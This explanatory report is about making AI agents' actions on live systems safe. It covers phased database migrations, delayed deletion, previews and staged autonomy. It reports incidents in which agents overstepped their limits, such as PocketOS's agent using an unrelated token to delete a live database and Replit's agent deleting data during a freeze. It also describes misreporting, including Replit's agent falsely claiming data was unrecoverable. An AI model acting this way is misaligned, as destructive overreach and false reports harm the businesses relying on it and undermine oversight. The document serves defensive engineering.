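Calling a tool early is safe only if the agent can discard a wrong guess. Looking up the wrong order does little harm, but issuing the wrong refund early defeats the purpose of making calls one at a time. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) therefore has developers mark each tool as safe or unsafe to run early. Tools that only read data may start immediately, while tools that change something wait for final confirmation.

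A coding agent can run steps early by making its changes in a copy. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs predicted steps in isolated copies of the agent's working environment, then applies the results in the original order after checking that they are still valid given what the earlier steps did. This made agents 1.31 times as fast on 100 software-repair tasks and 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks. It would not speed up refunds, because the agent can't make a private copy of a customer's bank account. *AOSpec* (2026), a similar system, doesn't run an action early if it can't isolate its effects.

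Ye and colleagues also tried acting on guesses in a live system. A fast model adjusted a setting that controls how a computer shares its processor between tasks, and a slower model corrected it every 10 to 15 seconds. Together they reached the best setting in about 13 seconds, compared with about 200 seconds for the slower model alone. A bad guess lasted only until the next adjustment replaced it, whereas a mistaken refund would not be replaced by the next action.

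Even calls that only read data can do harm. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) points out that existing systems treat an abandoned call as harmless if it left the task's data unchanged, although the outside service has already received the request. If the mail-order company's agent guesses wrongly and sends a customer's address to an outside checking service, the service has the address even if the agent discards the answer. Early calls also count towards any rate limit on the service, so wrong guesses can delay the calls the agent needs.

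## Changing a live database's structure in phases

Some jobs change a database's structure as well as its records. Suppose the mail-order company stores each customer's full name in one column, `name`, and wants to split it into two, `first_name` and `last_name`, so that its letters can begin "Dear Ms Okafor". This change, called a schema migration, affects every customer's record and every program that uses customer names.

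An agent could write one migration that adds the two columns, splits every name and deletes the old column, then release it with a new version of the company's program. This would probably work on a test copy. In the live system, old and new versions of the program run side by side during a rollout, and the old version fails as soon as it queries the deleted column.

Removing every mention of the column from the code may not make the column safe to delete. *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, part of the software company GitLab's rules for its developers, explains that GitLab's programs load the list of columns when they start and keep using it, so a program that started before the migration still expects the deleted column. Even changing a column's default value can cause errors, because a running program may keep using the old default.

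Migrations can also lock a table, which makes other programs wait. GitHub's *gh-ost* (2016) notes that adding, changing or removing a column blocked other work by default in MySQL, the database GitHub uses. Newer databases can make some of these changes almost instantly, but other changes still require rewriting the whole table. Changing one table can also lock another. At GitLab, deleting a table that refers to the users table locks the users table too.

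The third danger comes when the company rolls back after a failure. Reinstalling the old program does not bring back the column it needs, and restoring a backup would erase any changes customers have made since the backup.

### Expand, migrate and contract

The usual solution is to keep both forms of the data for a while. The company first expands the database by adding the new columns, then migrates its data and programs to them, and finally contracts the database by removing the old column. For the names, this takes seven steps:

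| Phase | Step | How to undo it | Check before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | 1. Add two empty columns | Delete them | Existing programs work as before |
| Migrate | 2. Write every new or changed name to both forms | Restore the previous program | Every machine runs the new version |
| Migrate | 3. Copy the existing names into the new columns | Empty the new columns | No customer is missing from the copy |
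| Migrate | 4. Compare the two forms | Nothing to undo | No unexplained differences for a week |
| Migrate | 5. Read names from the new columns | Read from `name` again | Every regular job has run without trouble |
| Contract | 6. Stop writing to `name` | Copy recent changes back into `name`, then restore the previous program | No program has used `name` for a month |
| Contract | 7. Delete `name` | Restore it from a backup | |

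The waits of a week and a month are examples. A company whose accounts program runs once a quarter would need to wait longer before deleting anything.

The company must not start copying until every machine writes both forms. Otherwise, a customer whose name was copied at noon might change it five minutes later through a machine running the old program, which would update only `name`. Rolling back step 2 after copying has begun causes the same problem, so the company would then have to copy the names again.

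The copying program should fill in only columns that are still empty, and should read and write each name in a single transaction. That way, it can't overwrite a newer name with an older one, and it can safely restart after a crash.

If the comparison in step 4 joins the new columns and checks the result against `name`, it will find missing text but not names split in the wrong place. "Mary Ann Smith" passes whether the surname is "Smith" or "Ann Smith". A person has to check a sample, and the company needs a rule for customers who have only one name.

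In step 5, the company can use a feature flag to switch a few customers at a time. Going back is easy because the programs still keep `name` up to date. That ends with step 6, so it makes sense to wait longest just before that step. Until then, the only overhead is some extra storage and a slightly larger write whenever a name changes.

The new columns have to accept empty values at first, because the old program doesn't fill them in. If the database requires a value in `name`, the company must remove that requirement before step 6, or it won't be able to add new customers.

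GitLab spreads even a simple column deletion over three monthly releases. The first release makes the program ignore the column, the second deletes it, and the third removes the instruction to ignore it. Developers must record the release and date from which the last step is safe.

GitLab adopted this rule in response to an incident in 2019. Developers used to put the first two steps into one change, and *Improve tooling and documentation to safely drop database columns* proposed separating them. After another incident, *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs* expanded the explanation of why the order matters.

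Waiting a few days between steps would not protect all of GitLab's customers, because some run the software on their own machines and install a whole release at once. If two steps were in the same release, those customers would get both together, even if GitLab had taken them a week apart on its own website.

### Why two neighbouring versions are safe

Google worked out the theory of phased changes for F1, the database for its advertising business. Hundreds of F1 servers shared one store of data, and they could not all switch to a new structure at the same moment. Rae, Rollins and colleagues proved in *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (2013) that such a system can change its structure without corrupting data if each step is small enough and no server is more than one version behind.

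Their example is adding an index, a separate list that helps a database find records quickly. Suppose the mail-order company adds an index of surnames in one step. A server using the new structure adds a customer called Okafor and a matching index entry. A server still using the old structure then deletes the customer but leaves the entry. A search of the index now finds an entry for a customer who is no longer in the database.

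F1 avoids this by putting two intermediate states between having no index and having a working one:

| State of the index | Servers add entries | Servers delete entries | Servers read the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | No | No |
| Delete-only | No | Yes | No |
| Write-only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The servers move down the table one row at a time. A leftover entry can arise only if some servers add entries while others don't delete them. Servers add entries in the write-only and public states, and fail to delete them only in the absent state. Neither write-only nor public is next to absent in the table, so servers one version apart can't leave an entry behind.

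An incomplete index does harm only if servers read it, which they do only in the public state. The only state adjacent to public is write-only, in which servers already add an entry for every new customer. Entries for existing customers are still missing, so F1 fills them in after every server has reached write-only and before any server moves to public.

If F1 skipped a state and went straight from delete-only to public, a server on the older version could add a customer without an index entry, and a server on the newer version would then miss that customer when it searched the index.

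In general, a change between two versions is safe if any operation under either version leaves the data valid under both. This rule is symmetrical, so going through the same states in reverse order safely removes an index.

F1 also has to ensure that no server falls two versions behind, even though it has no complete list of its servers. Each server holds a lease on its copy of the structure, typically for several minutes, and has to reread the current version to renew the lease. A server that can't renew its lease shuts down, and the data store rejects any write based on an expired version. F1 waits at least one lease period before introducing the next version, so a typical change that needs no copying takes 10 to 20 minutes.

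Over about ten weeks, Google made 19 such changes on a system of roughly 1,500 servers. The median write time rose from 107 to 179 milliseconds while a change was in progress, and the median query time barely changed. Writing out the proof also uncovered two subtle bugs in the system Google was already using. CockroachDB (2015), another database that runs on many servers, adopted the same intermediate states and the same limit of two versions.

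The mail-order company's seven steps follow the same logic. A program that writes both forms but reads only the old one treats the new columns as write-only. The company can skip the delete-only state because deleting a customer's record in an ordinary database deletes all its columns. If the company moved names to a separate table, it would need the delete-only state. Otherwise, the old program could delete a customer and leave the name behind.

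The company has no leases, though, so a sales report that somebody runs from a laptop once a month could be several versions behind without being shut down. The check before step 7 therefore looks at which programs actually use the column. The proof also covers only whether the data fits the structure, not whether "Ann Smith" is a surname.

### Copying rows without overloading the database

The company can copy its 200,000 customers' names in under a minute. Larger tables take much longer. GitHub's *Mitigating replication lag and reducing read load with freno* (2017) reported that some of its tables could take hours or days to rebuild, even at full speed.

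Copying at full speed can also harm the rest of the system. Large services usually keep replicas, copies of the main database that answer many of the read requests. If the main database changes faster than the replicas can update, a customer who has just corrected a name may still see the old one.

GitHub built gh-ost to control this. The tool works in four stages:

1. It creates an empty "ghost" table with the new structure.
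2. It copies rows from the original table in small batches.
3. Meanwhile, it reads the database's log of changes and applies each new change to the ghost table.
4. When the two tables match, it swaps them.

Between batches, gh-ost checks how busy the main database is and how far the replicas have fallen behind, and it pauses if either measure passes its limit. In a test run whose log Percona published, the batches were 1,000 rows and the limit on replica delay was 1.5 seconds.

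Earlier tools could not pause fully because they relied on triggers, small programs inside the database that copied each new change to the second table as it happened. An operator could stop copying old rows, but removing the triggers would have lost data, so the triggers kept adding work to an already overloaded database. At GitHub, the triggers sometimes made a table or the whole database inaccessible. Because gh-ost reads changes from the log instead, it can stop almost completely and catch up later.

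Suppose a large retailer has 200 million customers and copies 1,000 rows at a time, with each batch taking 0.1 seconds:

**200,000,000 / 1,000 = 200,000 batches**

**200,000 × 0.1 seconds = 20,000 seconds ≈ 5.6 hours**

If the tool rests after each batch for as long as the batch took, the job takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. If the replicas also fall behind for a quarter of the time, it takes nearly 15 hours. In gh-ost, operators can set the length of these rests with the `nice-ratio` option, and Severalnines explains that they can change it during the copying.

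Even with the pauses, which protect the database from overload, the tool copies 5,000 rows a second. A mistake in the rule for splitting names would affect three million customer records in ten minutes. The order of the phases protects customers from the wrong data. No program reads the new columns yet, so the retailer could correct the rule and start again without any customer noticing.

GitHub's *gh-ost* can postpone the final swap, which GitHub calls probably the most critical step. If the copying ends at two in the morning, the tool keeps the ghost table up to date until an engineer approves the swap. Its manual also recommends a dry run before each migration.

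Before using gh-ost on its main databases, GitHub completed thousands of migrations on replicas that served no customers. These tests rebuilt each table without changing its structure, so the copy should have been identical to the original. GitHub compared checksums of all the data to check. This comparison can't test a rule for splitting names, because a correct result would differ from the original.

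Vitess, a system for running MySQL on many machines, has a throttle shared by tools that copy data at the same time. According to Vitess' *Tablet throttler*, a program that makes large numbers of changes should check the throttle first, and the throttle blocks the changes while the replicas are behind. But if the throttle finds no replicas to measure, it allows the writes.

Even with controlled copying, the swap gives every program the new structure at once. A retailer that used gh-ost to replace `name` in one step would therefore still break the old version of its program. It can use gh-ost to add the columns, but it still has to go through the other phases.

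### How AI agents handle migrations

The best-documented evidence on AI agents and live migrations comes from accidents. A developer reported that on 28 July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 deleted all 22 tables of a live database while repairing its structure. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent used a planning command from Prisma, a popular database tool, and gave it the address of the live database instead of a disposable database. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

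Madden (2026), who leads the engineering team behind Prisma's open-source tool, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* why that was so destructive. Older versions of Prisma planned a migration by replaying all earlier ones in a scratch database, which they first wiped without confirmation. If the scratch database's address mistakenly pointed to the live database, planning a migration deleted the live data.

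Madden describes another case in which a request to add one field ended with 87 deleted tables. The settings pointed at the live database, and the tool's error message included the option that would override its warning. Madden argues that an agent follows such a message because it aims for a "green exit code", the signal that a command has succeeded. A year earlier, an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, as Fortune (2025) reported.

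In these cases, agents ran destructive commands on the wrong database or at the wrong time. These incidents don't show how well an agent would carry out a seven-step migration, and the available benchmarks don't test that either.

The database company Supabase (2026) tested agents on real tasks such as designing a database. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 completed every task in the building category without extra instructions, although each agent could retry once. However, agents tended to write migrations by hand even in projects where a tool generates them from a single description of the desired structure. Paco Cartones, a reader responding to Rossman's announcement of the benchmark, suggested also scoring whether agents work safely, for example by tempting them with a destructive command. Otherwise, an agent that deletes a table and rebuilds it correctly could get full marks.

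In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave eight models 21 tasks in a web application, including fixing bugs, improving security and adding small features. Opus 5 succeeded in 92% of its runs. Hidden tests checked the finished code, so a one-step migration could pass this kind of test.

Other research uses "migration" to mean translating software. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tested converting code from one make of database to another. A program that copied the most similar known example did better than every system based on a language model. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) had an agent rebuild 12 features of an old system. The agent reproduced all of the database operations in the simplest features but only 51% of those in the most complex. Errors like these would matter in step 2, where the new program has to write both forms correctly.

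A test of Tessl's *rails-migration-safety*, which gives agents written guidance on phased migrations, comes closer. Agents using it scored 91% on average, but over only three scenarios. A separate test listed by Tessl checks whether an agent can describe a safe way to rename a column, including writing to both columns and removing the old one last, but an agent that can describe these steps may still not wait between them.

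There seems to be no published test in which an agent takes a live migration through all its phases over several days, and no count of how often agents skip a phase. The evidence is thin outside databases too. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on agents that help run networks and cloud services. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change settings or carry out repairs.

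### Making an agent wait between phases

AI agents will probably run the phases together, because an agent usually works in one session and stops when its task is done. The agent in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* took 59 minutes for all 12 features, or about five minutes each. By contrast, the seven steps for splitting a name take weeks, even at a company that can copy all its data in 40 seconds.

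Testing also gives the agent an incentive to delete `name` at once. A test database usually has no old program still running, no monthly report and no customer changing a name halfway through, so the deletion passes every test, while leaving the column in place looks like unfinished work. *Agent-Safe Database Migrations with Expand-Contract and Rollback Checkpoints*, an engineer's blog post (negiadventures, 2026), describes an agent that sees a rename, writes a destructive migration, updates the program and moves on, while older jobs and rollback plans still need the old column. This is one engineer's impression, but it fits the incentives.

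Telling the agent to wait a month is weak protection, since a later session may know nothing of the instruction. The release pipeline can enforce the wait itself:

1. It accepts only one step per change and rejects any change that both adds the new columns and deletes the old one.
2. It records when a step has reached every machine, and starts the waiting period from that moment.
3. It runs the checks itself, such as counting the names that don't match, and does not accept the agent's report of the result.
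4. It alone holds the password that permits deleting a column. The agent can add columns and propose a deletion.

Some tools already provide parts of this. Prisma 8 labels every operation in a migration, so a pipeline can hold back anything marked "destructive". It also records the version of a database's structure and blocks any migration written for a different version. Madden correctly presents this as protection against running the wrong migration, but it enforces only the order of the steps. An agent could run all seven in order within a minute and pass every version check.

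GitLab's dates come closer to enforcing a wait if the agent can't edit them. A pipeline can avoid relying on editable dates by calculating the date from its own release records. F1's leases are stronger because a server that has missed an update can no longer write to the database.

None of this helps if the agent has the database's main password because, as Madden acknowledges, no tool can stop a program with that password from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma is building a service that runs migrations for the agent, so the agent never needs the password. The service will also make a backup immediately before each migration.

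## Delaying actions that cannot be undone

A backup taken just before a migration gives people time to find out that the migration was wrong. Other devices also put time between a command and its permanent effect:

| Device | What happens when an agent gives the command | Last chance to stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The system lists what the command would change and changes nothing | Before someone runs the command for real |
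| Staged changes | The change joins a list that a person can review | Before the person approves the list |
| Hold | The message or payment waits in a queue | Before the hold ends |
| Soft delete | The data disappear from normal use but stay in storage | Before the scheduled date for permanent deletion |
| Snapshot | The system saves a copy and then makes the change | Before the copy expires |

Dry runs, staged changes and holds postpone the effect, so somebody has to find the mistake by reading a list or a queue. But a soft delete hides the data immediately, so the people who need them will probably complain while there is still time to restore them.

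### Previews and holds

A dry run of the mail-order company's address agent would list up to 200,000 changes, far too many to read, so a summary would be more useful. If the summary showed that 9,000 addresses were about to lose a number, a clerk would probably look at a few and discover the flats above shops.

The real run also has to match the preview. Google's script for retiring network switches picked the right switches until its underlying data changed, so a morning dry run would not have helped if that change came at noon. It is safer to save the list from the dry run and let the real run act only on the items in it. The preview itself must be harmless, unlike the Prisma planning command that wiped live databases.

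Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, uses staged changes. Abdelwahab explains that if a customer changes a setting or removes a database there, the change takes effect only after the customer has seen the list of pending changes and deployed them. Railway's own AI agent also has to put destructive changes on such a list.

IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) quotes Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC, who would let an agent plan the work but leave critical steps, such as deleting dormant accounts, to an ordinary script. The script can also write an "undo file" that describes the original state.

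For emails and payments, a hold is often the only delay that helps. Suppose an agent queues R emails a minute and each waits H minutes. If people need D minutes to detect a fault and T minutes to empty the queue, the number of wrong emails that go out is at most

**R × (D + T − H)**

or none if H is longer than D + T. At ten emails a minute, with 11 minutes to detect the fault and empty the queue, a five-minute hold lets out 60 wrong emails and a 15-minute hold lets out none.

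Holding outgoing emails for longer reduces the number of wrong ones sent only if the fault is visible in the queue. If the company learns of the fault from customers' replies, a longer hold delays the first reply by the same amount, and just as many wrong emails go out.

### How PocketOS lost its database

Jer Crane tells the customer's side of the best-known case in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking.

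On 24 April 2026, PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it encountered a mismatch in login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.

To delete a volume on Railway, the agent needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent a single command to delete the volume, which held the live database.

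Anyone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent had used the API, the interface through which programs send commands, where deletion was immediate. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the command was permanent.

Another customer had already run into this gap on 13 April, when they used the same command while trying to fix a database that would not start and deleted the wrong one of two volumes. The customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), and a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

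PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, but Stripe kept charging them.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

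Crane and Railway disagree about some of the details. Crane thought the recent backups had been deleted with the volume, since Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the command made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. He does not say which copies Railway used. Crane also complained that customers could not restrict what a token may do. Railway did offer narrower tokens, although Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious.

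Early press reports also differ. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data, which matches Crane's first post but not the outcome. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* described an agent assigned to work on live infrastructure, but Crane says the task was in staging and the token gave broader access than anyone at PocketOS knew.

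Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession", which listed the rules it had broken. The list fits the instructions Crane says the agent had, so written rules did not stop it. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour window, as its *Changelog #0288* announced, and now also delays the deletion of backups. The window would almost certainly have spared PocketOS a weekend of disruption, because Crane noticed the deletion quickly.

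Even when deletion is delayed, the way to restore the data can be hard to find. Railway emails a link for restoring a volume to the workspace's administrators, according to a support reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer complained that the API reported a volume as deleted without mentioning the 48-hour delay before permanent deletion, and that the dashboard did not show volumes unconnected to any service. Because the volume was still there afterwards, the customer assumed the command had failed and kept trying. An AI agent could easily do the same, and might then look for a more forceful command.

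### Replit and The Challenge

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, and told him it could not be restored. Lemkin at first believed this, but later reported, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked. Fortune describes a manual recovery, while a Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the company's checkpoints, which are saved copies of a project, had reversed the deletion.

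The spokesperson said that the agent had made up its answer, and that Replit now has it search the documentation first. An agent's claim that data can or cannot be recovered is unreliable. Someone who wrongly believes the data are lost may start rebuilding from nothing, or keep working until the recovery period ends.

Replit also began automatically separating development databases from live ones and built a mode that limits the agent to planning. Separation would have helped more than a better rollback, because the agent would have deleted a test database instead of the live one.

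In October 2026, the company Mastiff lost the edited episodes of a nearly finished season of the Swedish television show The Challenge, which was due to start on 22 November. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that several hundred days of work had been lost, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the season to 2027.

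Whether an AI agent deleted the TV show's edit remains disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. The backup had failed, which nobody disputes, so the editors could not restore the edit. They could start again because the raw footage survived.

Google's *Data Integrity* argues that a company can know its data is recoverable only by regularly recovering it, and recommends automating full test restores. A test restore at Mastiff would have revealed the broken backup while the edit still existed.

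### How long the window has to be

A recovery period helps only if it is long enough:

**recovery period ≥ time to notice + time to restore**

The time to notice varies enormously:

| Mistake | Time until someone noticed | 48 hours enough to notice? | 7 days? | 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's database, 2026 | Under 10 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Atlassian's customer sites, 2022 | 8 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
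| Google Music's tracks, 2012 | 29 days | No | No | Yes |
| A wrong address for a customer who orders once a year | Up to a year | No | No | Probably not |

Even an obvious loss can go unnoticed until a short recovery window has closed. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour window closes at six on Sunday, 15 hours before the office opens. Google finds that people report or detect most data problems within 60 days, and lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common window lengths.

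Restoring deleted files also takes time. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* gives a rate of about ten million files an hour. At that rate, restoring a billion files would take 100 hours, so a customer with the default seven-day recovery period would have less than three days to notice the deletion.

Atlassian, which makes project management software, accidentally deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. It noticed quickly but still took two weeks to restore them. Atlassian (2022) explains that its engineers wanted to remove an old add-on from customers' sites. The team that requested the work supplied the IDs of whole sites instead of the add-on's IDs, and the deletion tool accepted either.

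The engineers had first tried the script on a list of 30 sites that contained the right numbers, and it had worked perfectly. This trial tested the code but not the data for the next run, which contained the fault. A dry run that printed "delete site" 883 times would have been much more likely to reveal it.

Monitoring raised no alarm because deleting a site was a normal operation. A customer reported a problem eight minutes after the script started, but Atlassian took another 67 minutes to connect the complaint with the script. No customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some waited up to 14 days because Atlassian's tools could restore single sites but not hundreds at once. The deletion had also removed some customers' contact details, which made it harder to tell them what was going on.

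Atlassian (2022) later announced that it would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it. Users lose access immediately and administrators see a notice, so people discover a mistake while it is still easy to reverse.

On 6 February 2012, Google Music first ran a redesigned program for erasing tracks that users had deleted. The program also erased tracks that users had kept, and nobody noticed until 6 March, when a user complained about songs that would not play. By then it had removed about 600,000 tracks from 21,000 users. Google found 436,223 of them on backup tapes and needed about a week to make them playable again. It had never backed up the other 161,000, but most of those came from its own shop, which still had copies. For the rest, Google had the music program on affected users' devices upload the files again.

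Monitoring the number of deletions can shorten the delay. Google suggests an alarm when deletions across all users pass an extreme level, such as ten times the 95th percentile of past rates. Counting each user's deletions separately could trigger false alarms when someone clears out an old collection.

### Routes around the delay

The PocketOS agent used a route that lacked the 48-hour window, though it did not set out to avoid the window. Atlassian's script had such a route built in. It could mark a site for deletion, which was recoverable, or delete it permanently, which Atlassian sometimes needs to do for legal reasons. TechRadar quotes the company's technology chief as saying that someone ran the script in the wrong mode.

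Google reports that its most devastating sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion code in programs they did not know well. An AI agent new to a codebase is in much the same position. Google's remedy is to build the delay into the storage system, so that new code in the programs that use it cannot skip the delay.

Google Cloud does not let anyone shorten the recovery period for a file that is already in it. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash folder that covers the dashboard, the API and the command line, but users can empty it at any time. An agent that may both delete a project and empty the trash can remove the project permanently without delay, so a company should give it only the first permission.

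### What undo can damage or miss

When PocketOS got its data back, its customers had been working from the three-month-old copy since the weekend. Replacing that copy with the recovered database would have erased anything they had entered in the meantime. Someone has to merge the two, which Google warns makes restoring much more complicated.

Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems in small tests of common tools. In one test, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row. Deleting the table undid the agent's work but also destroyed the row. A check against the starting state would still have passed, because the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. In another test, a colleague saved a new version of a project after the agent had saved one. The usual command for undoing the latest version removed the colleague's version from the project's history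 and left the agent's in place.

An undo file can avoid this for simple records. Before changing an address, for example, the agent's software saves the old and new values. To undo the change, it restores the old value only if the record still contains the new one, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person.

If saving the old value fails, Waghmare and Sufi give the action the rating it would have had without a saved copy. In their tests of file edits, that rating was irreversible, and the edit did not go ahead. *Always-On Agents* makes the related point that if nobody recorded which actions followed from a piece of bad information, nobody can later work out which ones to reverse.

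Rolling back an agent's own memory is also risky, because the agent loses the record of its mistake and may repeat it. Replit's rollback covers the database, the user's own edits and the conversation with the AI, according to documentation quoted by The Stack. To prevent repeated mistakes, *AgentRewind* (2026) keeps a note of what went wrong in earlier attempts when it restores the agent and its working environment together.

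*Revisable by Design* notes that an agent's memory can always return to an earlier point, but the outside world can do so only in part. The mismatch is worse when some of the agent's actions have already had effects outside the system. After a rollback, as after a restart, the agent may repeat something it has already done, such as emailing a customer an apology.

Restoring a snapshot cannot recall a sent email or reverse a settled bank transfer, though the money may be recoverable if the recipient or a bank cooperates. If an agent publishes a password, the company can change it but cannot take back anything somebody copied in the meantime. For disclosures, a delay is useful only if it comes before the action.

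### Storage, clutter and the duty to erase

Keeping deleted data usually costs little. Google Cloud works through the case of a customer who deletes 100,000 gigabytes over a year, keeps each file for seven extra days and pays $0.02 per gigabyte a month. With an average month of 30.4375 days, the extra cost is

**7 / 30.4375 × 100,000 × $0.02 = $459.96**

If the customer stores about ten times as much as it deletes, by Google Cloud's measure, that adds roughly 2% to the storage bill. A 90-day period would add about 30%. The cost is highest for companies that constantly create and delete temporary files, and they may reasonably turn the feature off for those files.

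Retained data can also cause problems. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer could not install a new copy of a program because the deleted volume still counted towards the account's limit. For databases, Backend Engineering Essentials' *Soft Deletes and Data Retention* lists more complicated queries, larger indexes and broken uniqueness rules among the less obvious problems. If the mail-order company marks a customer as deleted, every later query has to exclude that customer. An agent that compiles a mailing list without knowing this will send catalogues to people who closed their accounts. A returning customer may also be told that their email address is already in use.

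The law can limit how long a deletion may be delayed. The EU's GDPR gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have a company erase their data without undue delay, so a short recovery period is easier to defend than an indefinite one. Google Cloud allows up to 30 days for recovery and commits to removing data from all its systems, including backups, within about 180 days.

Restoring an old backup can also bring back personal data that the mail-order company has already erased. The company would need to keep a list of erasure requests, with as little personal information as possible, and repeat the erasures after every restore.

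Some permanent routes have to exist because of these duties. Atlassian's script had its permanent mode for compliance, and Google Music's engineers had been speeding up their erasing program to keep up with privacy requirements. The faster program was more likely to start one stage before the data it relied on were ready, and this caused it to erase the wrong tracks. A company can't put a 60-day delay on such a route if the law requires faster erasure, but it can withhold the route's password from general-purpose agents and cap how much the route erases in an hour.

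Google Cloud also erases some data by destroying the encryption key that makes it readable. This is quick, and it works on copies in old backups that would be slow to overwrite. But one mistaken command can make the live data and every backup unreadable at once, so deleting a key needs its own recovery period.

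## Trialling an agent and widening what it may do

With previews, approvals and ways to undo mistakes, a company can put an agent to work before it knows how reliable the agent is. It can then roll out the agent's authority in stages, loosening these safeguards one at a time as evidence builds up.

### From reports to independent action

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, part of its guidance on Agentic Workflows, describes a ladder. An agent first only reports what it finds, then shows the changes it would make, then makes them on a harmless target, and finally changes the live system. GitHub's ladder has no rung on which a person approves each live change, but Google and Microsoft both use one. With that rung added, the ladder for the mail-order company's address agent looks like this:

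| Rung | What the agent does | What this tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | Lists addresses that look wrong | Whether it finds real mistakes | Bad corrections |
| Previewed proposals | Writes out each correction for a clerk to read | Whether the corrections are right | Faults in making the change |
| Shadow mode | Makes the corrections in a copy of the database | Whether the changes work technically | Effects on customers |
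| Approved actions | Changes a live address after a clerk agrees | Whether parcels still arrive | What happens without the clerk |
| Autonomous actions within bounds | Changes up to 2,000 live addresses, ten a minute | Whether the limits and monitoring are good enough | Rare or slow faults |

A clerk should also check a sample of the addresses the agent left off its list of suspected mistakes, to see whether it missed any.

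Previews and shadow mode catch different faults. A preview would show the clerk that the agent wants to delete a flat number, but not that two copies of the agent running at once create the same customer record twice. GitHub says previews are usually enough when the main risk is poor judgement, and recommends shadow mode for testing permissions, simultaneous runs and protection against duplicates.

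GitHub also advises saving each prediction when the agent makes it, and recording whether a person or a program made any later correction. Suppose a second agent changes an address to match the first agent's suggestion. Without that record, the change would look like confirmation, although no person had checked the address.

### Google's levels of autonomy

Google grades the AI systems that help run its services by how much of an incident the software handles. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels:

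| Level | What the software does | What engineers still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | At most, monitors the system | Investigate, decide and act |
| L1 | Investigates and suggests a cause | Choose the fix and carry it out |
| L2 | Proposes a fix and carries it out after approval | Approve each fix |
| L3 | Chooses and carries out fixes for well-defined kinds of incident | Handle unfamiliar incidents |
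| L4 | Handles a whole incident, changing its approach if a fix fails | No routine part of the incident |

An agent that changes live systems starts at L2. It can move up only for specific kinds of incident, and only after a sustained, statistically significant record of success on "Golden" data, meaning past incidents whose correct handling human experts have verified.

Engineers produce Golden data during their normal work. When an engineer declares an incident under control, software suggests which actions solved it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestions. Every night, Google tests its agents on recent incidents. A language model grades their reasoning, and a fixed rule grades the fix they propose. An agent that answers "roll back" gets no credit unless it also names the exact program and version.

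Strict marking makes a high score more convincing, but the score measures agreement with what engineers did, so a different fix that would have worked equally well may count as wrong. A tired engineer may also accept the suggested labels without checking them, and the test would then reward an agent for making the same mistake as the labelling software. These incidents are already over, so the agent's fixes never take effect and the test can't reveal any harm they would cause.

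AI Operator is Google's agent for responding to alerts. It investigates several possible causes at once, chooses a fix and waits for a set time to see whether the alert clears. If the alert continues, the agent investigates again. If it can't find the cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it passes its notes to an engineer. It works at L3 on minor incidents and at L2 on critical operations, where an engineer has to accept the fix.

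AI Operator cannot change live systems directly. It sends its requests to Actus, the control system that checks for spare capacity before machines go out of service. Actus handles a request as follows:

1. It gives the agent a list of permitted tools and turns the agent's request into an exact plan.
2. It performs a dry run, checks that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions in progress that might conflict.
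3. If the risk is high, or the live system is behaving unusually, it downgrades an L3 request to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it.
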